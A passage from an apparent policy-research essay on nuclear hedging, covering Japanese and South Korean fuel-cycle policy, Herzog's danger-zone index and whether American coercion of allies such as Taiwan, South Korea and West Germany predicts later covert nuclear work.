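Some civilian fuels also bring a plant much closer to producing a bomb than its size suggests. *The Iran War*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that some advanced reactors work best with uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. A bomb is theoretically possible at about that level, but it would need an impractically large mass of uranium. Because most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon is done by 20 percent, a country with a stock of such fuel would need only around 500 more units of enrichment work for each bomb. A plant could supply that with a small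 fraction of the machines needed to fuel one reactor.

### Japan keeps building

Japan imports nearly all its fossil fuel and uranium, and since the 1950s its governments have planned to reprocess spent fuel and use the plutonium in breeder reactors. In 1977, the year the United States made Taiwan close its hot laboratory, the Carter administration objected to a Japanese pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai but then let it run. A 1988 cooperation agreement gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, so it did not have to ask each time. Since 2018, either government has been able to end that agreement with six months' notice.

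Japan's energy case for reprocessing has weakened. A sodium leak shut down Monju, the country's prototype breeder reactor, in December 1995, less than two years after it first ran, and the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. Without breeders, Japan can use the separated plutonium only in ordinary reactors, as mixed-oxide fuel. That fuel costs more than uranium fuel, and only a few Japanese reactors use it.

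Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited began building a commercial reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and expected to finish in 1997. In 2024 it postponed completion for the 27th time, to the year ending in March 2027. That same year, the public body that manages the project's funds estimated the lifetime cost, including decades of operation and eventual dismantling, at about 15 trillion yen (around $100 billion).

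The Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If one percent of that is plutonium, the plant would separate 8 tonnes a year, as much as Japan now holds at home. The rest of Japan's 45 tonnes is in Britain and France, whose plants reprocessed Japanese fuel. In 2018 the Japanese government promised to reduce the stock and to reprocess only what its reactors can use. If it keeps that promise, Rokkasho will have to run well below capacity, which will make each tonne of plutonium even more expensive.

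A customer would have given up on the plant, as the German power companies gave up on theirs in 1989 when France offered to reprocess their fuel. Japan has carried on partly for local reasons. Aomori, the prefecture that hosts Rokkasho, agreed to take spent fuel from the whole country because the plant was going to reprocess it. In 1998 the company promised in writing to remove the fuel if the project failed. The utilities would then have to take back thousands of tonnes, and some reactors might have to close for lack of storage. In September 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the government proposed to end nuclear power in the 2030s while continuing to reprocess. This made little sense as fuel policy, since few reactors would be left to burn the plutonium, but it postponed a confrontation with Aomori.

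The argument that the programme is also a hedge relies on what officials have said and studied. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan not have nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Dalton (2019), in *Policy Implications of Nuclear Hedging*, reports that Japanese governments have ordered studies of acquiring nuclear weapons several times and that, according to public reporting, none led to a decision to go further. By the criteria used here, these papers count as official interest, although a study that ends in rejection is weak evidence of it.

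Hedging alone does not explain the size of Japan's reprocessing programme. A government that wanted only the ability to build a bomb could have stopped at the Tokai pilot plant and saved most of the money. The original plans make sense as energy policy for a country that ran 54 reactors before 2011, and local politics explains much of why the programme continued afterwards. A wish to keep the option of a bomb open may still have made ministers more willing to pay. The motive for the enrichment plant is equally unclear. About fifteen reactors have restarted since Fukushima, but the plant's newer centrifuges could not fully supply even one of the larger ones. Technical trouble and delay could explain this low capacity, but so could a government that cared more about having the skill than about producing fuel.

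### South Korea's case for making its own fuel

South Korea has a stronger energy case for enrichment today than most countries that already have it. It runs 26 power reactors, and The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US begin nuclear talks on Seoul’s submarine, fuel-cycle bids* describes it as the only country with that much nuclear power that imports all of its fuel. If each reactor needed 92,000 units of enrichment work a year, the fleet would use about 2.4 million. The true figure is lower because a few of the reactors run on natural uranium, but it is still enough to justify a large commercial plant, and the same amount of work could enrich uranium for more than 400 bombs a year.

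South Korean Foreign Minister Cho Hyun said on television in August 2025 that the country had to import fuel for all 26 of its nuclear plants and felt the need to reprocess fuel and make its own, according to The Sun's *South Korea minister says agreed with US to discuss nuclear fuel reprocessing*. The war in Iran strengthened this argument. Connery (2026), a former American nuclear official, writes in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* that South Korea imports about 94 percent of its energy and gets around 70 percent of its crude oil from the Middle East, mostly through the Strait of Hormuz. Connery lists other motives, including fuel for advanced reactors and for reactors that Korean companies sell abroad. Seoul also says it needs reprocessing to manage its nuclear waste.

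These reasons have limits. A Korean enrichment plant would still run on imported uranium, although the country could buy that from more suppliers and store it easily. Investment abroad can provide some of the same security, and Connery describes plans by the state reactor company KHNP and POSCO International to cooperate with the American firm Centrus on enrichment in Ohio. Reprocessing does not eliminate waste, because the most radioactive part still needs disposal.

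### An American veto, and how Seoul has lived with it

The United States controls choices about enrichment and reprocessing through the 123 Agreement, named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act. Countryman (2015) told the US Senate on behalf of the State Department that all such agreements include American consent rights over storage, transfer, enrichment and reprocessing. Davenport (2025) recounts in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* that South Korea agreed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing in its first 123 Agreement, in 1972.

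The present agreement, signed in June 2015, opened a narrow path. Nikitin and Holt (2015), in *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, a briefing for the US Congress, summarise its terms:

- South Korea may enrich uranium to as much as 20 percent, but only after consultation in a joint high-level commission and with further written American agreement.
- Either side must consent before the other reprocesses material covered by the agreement.
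- South Korea may send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing into mixed-oxide fuel without asking again.
- It may carry out the first stage of pyroprocessing, a method that uses molten salt, because that stage turns spent fuel into metal without separating plutonium.

The agreement lasts until 2035. The Korea Herald reports that Washington has never approved any enrichment under it, and that joint research on pyroprocessing has stalled. The agreement makes reprocessing depend on American consent. Korean newspapers often describe reprocessing as banned, which has so far been accurate for commercial reprocessing in South Korea.

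According to The Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S*, South Korea could in theory enrich uranium under the agreement by using materials and equipment that did not come from the United States, but it has refrained out of consideration for the alliance. The treaty text is therefore only part of the reason Seoul does not enrich. This fits Miller's argument that governments dependent on the United States avoid steps they expect it to punish.

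The permission to send spent fuel abroad also tests the waste argument. In 2015 Nikitin and Holt found no plans to use it, though storage was already a concern in South Korea. There were good reasons to decline, since sending fuel to France would be expensive and the waste would normally come back. But a reprocessing plant at home would cost more and leave the same waste, so these reasons also weaken the case for building one.

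Shim (2025), in *Toward a Mutually Complementary Revision of the ROK-US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, argues that requiring case-by-case consent restricts South Korea's sovereign rights and harms its energy security and ability to manage waste. The complaint about rights is better founded than the one about waste, because the NPT allows members to enrich and reprocess under safeguards, and Japan has had American consent for decades.

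### What Washington promised in 2025 and what has followed

President Trump and President Lee Jae-myung met in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025, and their governments published the terms two weeks later. According to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting with President Lee* (2025), the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean civil enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, consistent with the existing agreement and subject to American law. It also "has given approval" for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. South Korea therefore received a decision on the submarines but only support for further negotiation on enrichment and reprocessing.

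Wi Sung-lac, Lee's national security adviser, acknowledged the next day that South Korea would have to adjust the existing agreement before it could enrich or reprocess. Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025) reports that he also insisted the plans were solely economic and had nothing to do with nuclear potential. His insistence is weak evidence of motive, because a government that needs American consent would say the same whether or not it was true. Davenport notes that the US Energy Department had designated South Korea a "sensitive country" in December 2024, a label for states that pose a proliferation risk. President Yoon Suk Yeol, Lee's predecessor, had suggested that the country might need nuclear weapons.

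The submarine plan complicates the energy explanation. Seoul wants to fuel the boats with uranium enriched to below 20 percent, but the 2015 agreement forbids any military use of the material it covers. Wi expected the United States to supply the fuel, in which case the submarines would not require a Korean enrichment plant. In June 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the enrichment talks "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and said the submarines would need a separate agreement. Yet The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*, a Reuters report, also says that the ministry had earlier presented wider fuel-cycle rights as support for the submarine plan. The war in Iran and the submarine programme both give Seoul reasons to want fuel that no foreign government can withhold, and the submarine programme is a military reason, though it does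 not involve nuclear weapons.

The first talks took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026, months late. The Korea Herald blamed the delay on a Korean investigation into a data breach at Coupang, an online retailer listed in the United States, and on the slow passage of a Korean law needed for $350 billion of promised investment. The two governments agreed to set milestones and review progress during the year. Connery mentions further conversations between experts, but *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reported on 8 November that the security discussions had effectively stalled since the June talks. The presidential security office conceded that delays in the investment projects were holding up the discussions.

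A year after the summit, South Korea therefore has no American consent to enrich or reprocess, no revised agreement and no plant. It has gained American political support and has a growing stake in American enrichment. Under the definition of coercion used earlier, tying progress to investment is an offer rather than coercion, because South Korea has never had the consent that Washington is withholding. Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, reports that an American official told reporters in October that the existing agreement did not prevent Korean firms from taking part in the American nuclear expansion and that the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity. That capacity is meant to supply reactors abroad too, so Washington also has a commercial reason to keep South Korea as a customer.

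American policy towards Saudi Arabia weakens the idea that energy need decides who gets enrichment and reprocessing plants. Connery writes that the proposed American–Saudi nuclear agreement reportedly omits a ban on both activities and could allow a study of an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which has no commercial reactors. If Congress does not block the agreement, South Korean officials will ask why their country, with 26 reactors, must wait.

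### Herzog's danger zone

Herzog (2020), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”*, argues that South Korea would become less likely to build a bomb if it got commercial fuel-cycle plants. In his view, a state with few fuel-cycle facilities cannot build a weapon, and a state that has mastered the whole cycle without building one has already passed up its best opportunities. He sees the greatest risk in between, when a state can make fissile material but its programme is too small to be useful for electricity.

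Herzog scores each country from 0 to 10 on eight elements of its nuclear programme. Enrichment and reprocessing are worth up to two points each, and mining, conversion, fuel fabrication, heavy water, research reactors and power reactors up to one each. Larger plants and longer experience score higher. He applied the index to 14 countries in years that mattered for their programmes. South Africa scored 4.4 in 1982, when it had two devices, North Korea 5.5 at its first test in 2006, and India 6.5 at its first test in 1974. He therefore places the danger zone between 4.4 and 6.5. Libya was below it, at 2.4, when it gave up its programme. Argentina and Brazil were above it, at 7.2 and 6.6, when they joined the NPT in the 1990s.

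The mechanism is partly economic and similar to Miller's, since building a bomb would put a large civilian industry's foreign supplies at risk. Herzog adds that a state that wants a weapon is unlikely to finish a full civilian programme first. He found that South Korea was still in the danger zone in 2019, and concluded that commercial plants there, under inspection, would tie it more closely to the international fuel market and reduce the risk.

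*Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a computer study, simulates the steps to a bomb as a network of tasks of uncertain length and estimates how long a state would take once it had decided to build one. It finds that pyroprocessing, conventional reprocessing or commercial enrichment would each shorten South Korea's time, enrichment most of all. This is compatible with Herzog's finding, because Herzog asks whether a government will decide to build a bomb, while the simulation assumes it has. A commercial plant may make a government less likely to decide to build a bomb but able to build one much faster if it does.

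Under Herzog's index, a commercial enrichment plant earns 1.6 points as soon as it opens, so South Korea could, oddly, leave the danger zone by building the plants that most shorten its route to a bomb. Whether it would then be safer depends on the claim about intentions, for which the evidence is thin. The zone's boundaries come from a handful of countries that built weapons, and the countries above it include rich American allies that may have refrained because of their alliances. Herzog also says the finding holds only if there is no dramatic change such as the loss of a nuclear-armed protector, which is the change people now worry about for South Korea.

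### Where energy is the reason and where it is the excuse

Reactor numbers turn out to be a poor guide to which of the nine states have sensitive plants.

| State | Power reactors | Sensitive plants | What energy need at home explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 54 before 2011, about 15 restarted since | Enrichment and reprocessing | The plans, but not the willingness to pay |
| South Korea in 1975 | None running yet | Ordered a small French reprocessing plant | Very little |
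| South Korea today | 26 | None, but wants both | Enrichment better than reprocessing |
| Taiwan in the 1980s | 6 | Secret hot cell | Nothing |
| Sweden | 12 at the peak, 6 today | None of commercial size | Why it bought fuel abroad |
| Netherlands | 1 | Large enrichment plant | Little, since most of the output is for export |
| Germany | None since 2023 | Enrichment plant at Gronau | Nothing today |

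Sweden had as good an energy case for enrichment and reprocessing as any country. After giving up the heavy-water design, it built twelve light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and need enriched fuel, and bought the enrichment abroad. In 2022 its government approved a repository that will bury spent fuel without reprocessing it. Sweden's experience shows that a country can run many reactors without its own enrichment plant, at least while its suppliers are reliable.

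The enrichment plants in the Netherlands and Germany have outgrown or outlasted domestic demand. Both belong to the three-country company Urenco and sell to power companies around the world. Economics explains them as an export business, but the locations of reactors would not predict them.

Energy was only an excuse for South Korea's pursuit of a reprocessing plant in 1975. The French plant, which Seoul defended as a research project, could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year from about two tonnes of ordinary spent fuel, a tenth of what one large reactor discharges. That was too little to help the electricity industry, but more than enough plutonium for a bomb. South Korea's first power reactor did not start commercial operation until 1978. Taiwan's hot cell in the 1980s had no energy purpose, because it was designed around a research reactor and Taiwan's six power reactors ran on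 imported fuel.

Taiwan has since lost its energy justification for enrichment and reprocessing as well. It shut down its last power reactor, the second unit at Maanshan, on 17 May 2025. Voters backed a restart in a referendum that August, but too few took part for the result to count. Unless reactors return, an enrichment plant in Taiwan would have no domestic reactors to fuel and a reprocessing plant would have no new spent fuel to treat, so foreign governments would immediately suspect a weapons program.

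South Korea's present request is harder to judge, and the terms it would accept would be better evidence of its motives than its officials' statements. A government that wanted only secure fuel might settle for shares in foreign plants and a large stockpile, or for a plant at home jointly owned with foreign partners, as Germany did at Gronau. One that wanted a hedge would hold out for a plant under its own control, but so would one that feared its ally might cut off fuel deliveries, for reasons unrelated to a bomb.

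## Whether the path into restraint still predicts hedging

South Korea and Taiwan, the two states with the most hidden nuclear work, had faced both American threats and the most dangerous neighbours. Whether the threats affected hedging independently of the neighbours depends partly on how they could push a government to hedge and how they could also make hedging harder.

### How pressure could produce a hedge

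A government that started a weapons programme because it feared an attack will still fear one after it agrees to stop under threat. It gave in because the likely loss of protection outweighed the value of the programme, and this balance can change if its protector elects a new president or decides to leave anyway. Keeping part of the programme is a way to prepare for that.

Experts are the easiest part of a weapons programme to keep. South Korea's warhead designers went on studying high explosives after 1976, and Taiwan's institute kept its reactor staff for another decade. A protector may have to accept this to get an agreement. The Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, summarises a statistical study which found that latency made states more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to abandon a programme, because they could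 restart it more cheaply. If that is right, a government gives in more readily when it can keep the means to restart, so a quick settlement may include a hedge.

Pressure can also push nuclear work into secrecy, because a government that cannot run a plant openly must either stop the work or hide it. Australia's scientists could continue their enrichment research publicly after 1973 because no ally was trying to close the laboratory.

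The last effect is on trust. Kelly (2025), in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation*, argues that threats do particular damage between democracies. The United States claims to lead a community of liberal states that settle their disputes by persuasion. Threatening one of them weakens that claim, and both the target and the states looking on may respond by hedging. Kelly uses "hedging" to mean loosening the alliance rather than keeping the option to build a bomb. Examples include limiting American access to bases, avoiding plans to confront China and withdrawing from joint technology projects.

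The two kinds of hedging could be connected, since a government that trusts its protector less has more reason to want insurance. Kelly does not test this connection. He examines whether the current argument between Seoul and Washington follows the course his theory predicts, and Washington had not yet decided whether to coerce Seoul when he wrote. The 1970s cases offer little evidence, because South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships then. West Germany was the only democracy among the three coerced states, and it did no known covert work afterwards.

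### How pressure could prevent one

American pressure also deprived governments of the means to hedge. In Taiwan it forced the closure of the hot laboratory and eventually the reactor. Hersman and Peters add that after 1979 the United States had Taiwan return 80 kilograms of what they call spent plutonium, presumably still inside used fuel. Once separated, that would have been enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

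Suppliers can keep refusing to sell nuclear technology after the crisis that prompted them to refuse has ended. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test and published common guidelines in 1978. South Korea still has no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, decades after the United States blocked its purchase of a French reprocessing plant.

Monitoring may have the largest effect on covert work. By Hersman and Peters's dates, Washington took about nine years to uncover Taiwan's first weapons effort and roughly one year to uncover the second. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, since other accounts place the renewed weapons work earlier in the 1980s, and much of the credit belongs to one informant. But even a modest rise in the chance of discovery matters for a project that takes years. A secret project with a 10 percent chance of being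 found in any one year has a 59 percent chance of surviving for five years. If the yearly chance of being found is 50 percent, the chance of surviving five years falls to 3 percent.

Miller found that civilian reactors make hidden weapons work easier to detect and sanctions costlier, and attributes much of this to governments that feared nuclear energy would spread the bomb and adopted policies to prevent it. Their fear may therefore have helped prevent the spread they expected.

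These effects lead to two predictions. A coerced state should have fewer plants than a similar state that nobody threatened, because the stronger power removed them or stopped their sale. It should also do more of its remaining work in secret, unless monitoring is good enough to discourage that too.

### Why the coerced states would look worse anyway

Threatened states are more likely both to attract coercion and to hedge, so coercion can appear to cause hedging even when it has no effect. As an invented example, suppose there are 40 states, 20 highly threatened and 20 less threatened, and a stronger power coerces 15 of the highly threatened states and 5 of the others. If 60 percent of the highly threatened states and 20 percent of the less threatened ones hedge, whether or not anyone coerces them, then 10 of the 20 coerced states hedge, compared with 6 of the 20 uncoerced states.

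| Invented states | Highly threatened | Less threatened | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 15, of which 9 hedge | 5, of which 1 hedges | 20, of which 10 hedge (50%) |
| Not coerced | 5, of which 3 hedge | 15, of which 3 hedge | 20, of which 6 hedge (30%) |

In the example, coercion has no effect on hedging. Among highly threatened states, 60 percent hedged whether or not they were coerced, and among less threatened states, 20 percent did. But a researcher who compared only the totals would find that 50 percent of the coerced states hedged, against 30 percent of the rest, and might conclude that coercion causes hedging.

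The same imbalance can hide a benefit of coercion. Suppose coercion cut the rate of hedging by a third, to 40 percent among highly threatened states and about 13 percent among the others. Overall, about 33 percent of coerced states would then hedge, compared with 30 percent of uncoerced ones. The totals would make pressure look slightly counterproductive even though it had reduced hedging.

Comparing states at the same level of threat solves the problem in the example because every combination of threat and coercion includes several states. Among the nine real states, the United States coerced every one that faced a threat from a superpower's ally or a hostile neighbour as severe as South Korea's and Taiwan's, and none that faced little threat, so two of the four combinations are nearly empty.

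Hedging can also cause the pressure. McKinney summarises a 2017 study in which Mehta and Whitlark found that American allies with enrichment or reprocessing were more likely to lose American aid and to face non-proliferation sanctions. Fuhrmann found that such allies eventually hosted more American troops. Washington may punish an ally's nuclear work and then reassure the ally once it holds back. A state's nuclear capability comes before the pressure or reassurance as well as after it, so researchers need to establish the order of events before they can call hedging a response to pressure.

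The coerced group also includes only states that complied, and many pressured states do not. Petrovics (2021) writes in *The Right Tool* that military force, threats and economic sanctions against nuclear programmes are expensive and fail more often than not, though they may discourage other governments from starting one. Pakistan built its bomb despite American sanctions, so it is not in the group. The states that complied were probably unusually dependent on their protector. That dependence would also restrain them afterwards, which would make coercion look more effective than it is.

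Hersman and Peters drew their sample in a similar way. Their list of 18 states that rolled back includes Libya and Ukraine but omits North Korea, because it went back on its agreements. Leaving out relapses makes sense when studying what successful rollbacks have in common, but it would be a serious mistake in a study of how often restraint lasts.

### The nine states side by side

The table lists the explanations alongside the outcomes. The pressure column gives each state's grades on the pressure scale, first for joining the NPT and then for ending weapons work. The last three columns give the outcomes on the three yardsticks. Taiwan's record counts from 1977.

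| State | Pressure | Threat | Energy need for plants at home | Plants held | Covert or unreported work | Official interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1 / 4 | Severe | Moderate until 2025, none now | Laboratory, dismantled | Serious, until 1988 | High until 1988 |
| South Korea | 2 / 3 | Severe | Low in 1975, high now | Laboratory | Small experiments, last in 2000 | Documented until 1981; open interest in enrichment now |
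| West Germany | 3 / – | High until 1990 | High until the phase-out, none since 2023 | Commercial enrichment; pilot reprocessing until 1990 | None known | Thin |
| Japan | 2 / – | Moderate, later high | High | Commercial enrichment; pilot reprocessing, larger plant unfinished | None known | Some studies and statements |
| Switzerland | 2 / 1 | Moderate until 1990 | Moderate, met by imports | None | Secret committee; overlooked uranium | Persistent in the army, weak among ministers |
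| Sweden | 1 / 2 | Moderate | High, met by imports | Laboratory, closed by 1972 | None known | None known |
| Australia | 1 / 1 | Low | None | Laboratory | None known | Little |
| Netherlands | 0 / – | Moderate until 1990 | Low | Commercial enrichment | None known | None known |
| Canada | 0 / – | Low | Low, since its reactors use natural uranium | Laboratory, briefly | None known | None known |

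Some of the laboratory dates come from McKinney's list of latent states, which is taken from Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset. The list records laboratory work in South Korea from 1979 to 1982 and from 1990 to 2012, in Australia until 1983 and from 1992 to 2007, and in Canada from 1990 to 1993. For Taiwan it gives only 1976 and 1977, so it misses the hot cell that Americans found in 1988. The dataset is more reliable for plants that operated than for hidden ones that governments closed before they could run.

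Coerced states did more covert work. Two of the three, Taiwan and South Korea, had records of serious concealment, while none of the six low-pressure or merely pressed states did, unless Switzerland's forgotten uranium counts. But the evidence is thin. If the three "coerced" labels were assigned at random among the nine states, both concealers would receive one about one time in twelve. If Switzerland counts as a third concealer, at least two of the three would receive one about 23 percent of the time. These figures are not a proper test, since coercion was not assigned at random, but they show how easily nine cases could produce such a pattern.

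The prediction about plants does worse, because both groups operated them at the same rate. One of the three coerced states, West Germany, operated a plant of pilot size or larger after its renunciation, as did two of the other six, Japan and the Netherlands.

Japan, West Germany and the Netherlands also had their plants early. By McKinney's dates, each had pilot-scale capacity before it ratified the NPT, West Germany eight years before. South Korea ratified in 1975 without a plant, as suppliers were becoming stricter. Its failure to get one may have been due as much to its late start as to any threat to its loans or troops. Its lower level of industry in the 1970s was another obstacle, and Mehta and Whitlark found a strong link between industrial capability and latency. But South Korea now has an advanced nuclear industry and still no plant, so its industrial level no longer explains the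 lack of one. Its long wait for American consent is therefore better evidence of lasting constraint than its failure to get the French plant.

West Germany breaks the pattern on both counts because it had large plants and no known covert work. It is also the least certain member of the coerced group. Dropping it would make coercion match covert work perfectly, but only because the group would then contain just the two most threatened states.

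Keeping West Germany in the group is more informative. Washington accepted its centrifuges, and West Germany is not known to have hidden anything. Whether a state hides nuclear work may therefore depend more on what its protector allows after it gives up the bomb than on how the protector got it to do so. The two factors are related, however, because Washington was more tolerant of governments it did not suspect.

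### Four pairs

A matched pair can hold some of these influences steady, though never all of them.

South Korea and Japan are both American allies that host American troops, have hostile neighbours and have almost no fuel of their own. Saint-Gobain, the French company that South Korea approached, had also designed Japan's pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai. Japan ended up with large open plants, while South Korea ended up with none and did small secret experiments. The theory of coercion would attribute this to the difference in American treatment. But Japan had ordered its plant before India's nuclear test frightened the suppliers, had no known weapons programme at the time, and was much richer. Its public also strongly opposed nuclear weapons, while South Korea was a dictatorship with a hostile army across the border. The United States treated the two countries differently partly because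 they already differed in these ways.

The comparison of West Germany and the Netherlands has fewer of these problems. Both belonged to NATO, faced the same enemy and accepted EURATOM inspections. They joined Urenco under the same treaty and ratified the NPT on the same day. The United States had put heavy pressure on West Germany and none on the Netherlands. The two states behaved almost identically on enrichment, and neither is known to have concealed anything. West Germany went further only in reprocessing, which its much larger reactor fleet could explain, and its industry gave that up in 1989. West Germany was also larger and more exposed to a Soviet attack, and some of its leading politicians had wanted a bomb. All these differences should have made it hedge more, as should coercion if it encourages hedging. It hedged little more than the Netherlands, which is the best evidence among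 the nine states that coercion leaves no lasting effect of its own, provided the American pressure on Bonn really was coercion.

Sweden and Switzerland hedged to different degrees even though neither was threatened. Both were rich neutrals that had studied building a bomb and bought foreign fuel for their reactors, and their pressure grades add up to the same modest total. Yet Swiss officers kept a committee on threshold status going for nearly two decades after Switzerland signed the NPT, while Sweden's defence institute moved into disarmament work. Sweden had settled the matter through a public fight within its governing party, whereas Swiss ministers neither endorsed the army's wish nor clearly rejected it until the 1980s. Expected Western help may also have made Sweden feel safer. Coercion can't explain this difference, so a similar gap between a coerced state and an uncoerced one could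 also have other causes.

The last pair, South Korea and Taiwan, were both coerced. The United States pressed both in the mid-1970s, when both were authoritarian, dependent on American arms and reactor fuel, and in real danger. Taiwan later built a hot cell, while South Korea's later breaches involved quantities too small to be useful for a weapon. The expert panel that Hersman and Peters convened ranked the American security guarantee as the most important influence on South Korea's rollback. For Taiwan, it ranked foreign pressure first and the guarantee second. Washington ended its defence treaty with Taiwan soon after making it stop its weapons work.

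This fits Korda's argument that threats without guarantees push allies towards hedging. South Korea received both threats and guarantees. The timing fits the argument less well, because Taiwan is not known to have resumed weapons work until years after it lost the treaty. The two countries also differed in their equipment and their leaders.

### States pressed by Moscow or by several powers

All nine states dealt mainly with Washington. Moscow also pressed its clients to join the NPT, and its allies had a better record of restraint than America's. Of the thirty or so states that Lanoszka counts as having at least considered nuclear weapons, more than half had ties to the United States, while only China, North Korea and Romania had defence treaties with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union kept tighter control over its allies' politics, gave them less sensitive equipment and took back the spent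 fuel from the reactors it supplied. Its record is therefore better evidence about the effect of controlling supply than about the effect of threats.

North Korea is the most serious case of a state that broke out after joining the treaty. It joined in December 1985 after the Soviet Union promised to supply power reactors if it did. Because this was an offer, the pressure rates a 2 on the scale for joining, and saying Moscow forced North Korea to join would be too strong. The Soviet reactors never arrived. North Korea was already building its own plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* traces the country's 1993 withdrawal notice to the exposure of undeclared plutonium work.

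Serious coercion came in 1994, when the United States sought UN sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. North Korea agreed to freeze the site in return for two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. In McKinney's list, its pilot-scale capacity stops in 1993 and resumes in 2003, which matches the freeze. During that interval it also began secret work on enrichment. When American officials confronted it with the evidence in 2002, the agreement collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty the following January. The freeze and the secret enrichment fit the expectation that coercion should produce fewer plants and more secrecy, though North Korea had been hiding nuclear work before anybody threatened it. It also had no ally comparable to the United States after the Soviet collapse, and it went well beyond hedging by building a bomb.

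Libya's record also shows that joining the NPT did not mean giving up the pursuit of a bomb. Libya ratified the treaty in May 1975, the same year the Soviet Union agreed to provide a research reactor. It seems to have ratified in exchange for the reactor, so this again looks like a response to an offer. Libya then ran secret laboratory work, which McKinney's list dates from 1982, and began buying centrifuges from A.Q. Khan's network in the late 1990s. It pursued a bomb for most of its membership, so "hedging" is too mild a word.

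In December 2003 Libya renounced the programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States, which flew much of the equipment out within weeks. The pressure deserves a 4, although the threat was less explicit than in Taiwan. American officials credited the invasion of Iraq that year. Others thought Gaddafi mainly wanted an end to sanctions, which had lasted so long that lifting them resembled a reward. Libya showed no known sign of hedging between 2003 and Gaddafi's fall in 2011. The complete removal of its equipment may explain this, or Libya may have lacked the engineers to rebuild what it had bought abroad.

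Ukraine did the opposite of what a theory of resentment and fear would predict. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. The United States and Russia both wanted them moved to Russia. Washington at first made closer relations depend on this, but Ukraine had little existing American help to lose, so most of that pressure came from withholding new benefits. Russia had more leverage because Ukraine owed it large sums for gas, and in 1993 Moscow tied debt relief to concessions that included the warheads. The evidence supports a score of 2 or a low 3 for joining the NPT. Ukraine joined in December 1994 in exchange for security assurances, money for dismantlement and reactor fuel.

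When Ukraine's parliament approved accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it attached a statement that it would regard a nuclear power's threat or use of force against its territory as an extraordinary event, the treaty's ground for withdrawal. This reserved a legal exit, as Japan and West Germany had done. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine had the clearest grievance of any state that had given up nuclear weapons. But it had sent away its last highly enriched uranium by 2012, and it neither left the treaty nor is known to have started secret weapons work. President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly questioned the value of the 1994 bargain in 2022 but did not announce a weapons programme. Ukraine runs a large reactor fleet without enrichment or reprocessing, depends on foreign governments for arms, and would have to build any enrichment or reprocessing plant within range of Russian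 missiles. Despite past pressure, a severe threat and a broken promise, Ukraine did not develop a nuclear hedge, because it lacked the means and had too much to lose.

These cases weaken the idea that how a state entered the treaty predicts whether it will cheat. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq as members that tried to evade the treaty with covert work. Iran, Iraq and Syria had all ratified by early 1970, with no well-documented threat behind any of those decisions. North Korea and Libya joined to get reactors. None of these five best-known evaders seems to have joined because of a threat, so coerced entry cannot have been necessary for serious cheating. An unforced signature may just as easily mean that a government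 did not care about the promise.

### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to compare later hedging by coerced and uncoerced states directly. The nearest work addresses related questions. Ndzana Ndzana's doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, *Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics* (2024), compares American coercive diplomacy against Iran, Libya and South Africa. Because all three came under pressure, the cases can help to show when coercion works but not what the same states would have kept without it. *Delaying Doomsday*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Rupal Mehta's 2019 book, summarises her advice to make nuclear weapons harder to acquire and easier to surrender. The book is about why states give up programmes, not what they keep afterwards.

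The statistical studies have a different gap. McKinney models which states start enrichment or reprocessing, and leaves out the years in which a state only keeps a laboratory it already has. The models include threats, rivalry, wealth and NPT membership but not American coercion. In one of them, NPT members had about 95 percent lower odds than other states of acquiring a pilot-scale plant in a given year. This result fits poorly with Kaplow's view that membership raises latency, but it can't show whether the treaty restrained its members or attracted governments that were already restrained. States that wanted plants had reason to build them before joining, as three of the nine did, and governments with no interest in plants had no reason to delay joining.

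Researchers have met the same obstacle in studying weapons themselves. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* surveys 13 quantitative studies of the treaty, whose results vary, and examines whether statistics can identify its effect. Coercion is harder to study than treaty membership, because the date a state joins is public and a private warning may leave no record. Seaborg's remark to a Swedish scientist in 1963 is known only because someone recorded it. If similar remarks to Dutch or Canadian officials went unrecorded, some of the low grades are wrong.

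Comparing pressured states with unpressured ones also assumes that pressure on one state did not affect the others. Kelly expects other states to trust Washington less after it threatens an ally, and Petrovics allows that the threat may deter them from starting nuclear programmes. Either effect would make the unpressured states a poor baseline. Japan ratified the NPT the year after Washington began to press Seoul, and Japanese officials knew that the United States had started to object to reprocessing. Japan's openness may be partly due to how the United States treated South Korea.

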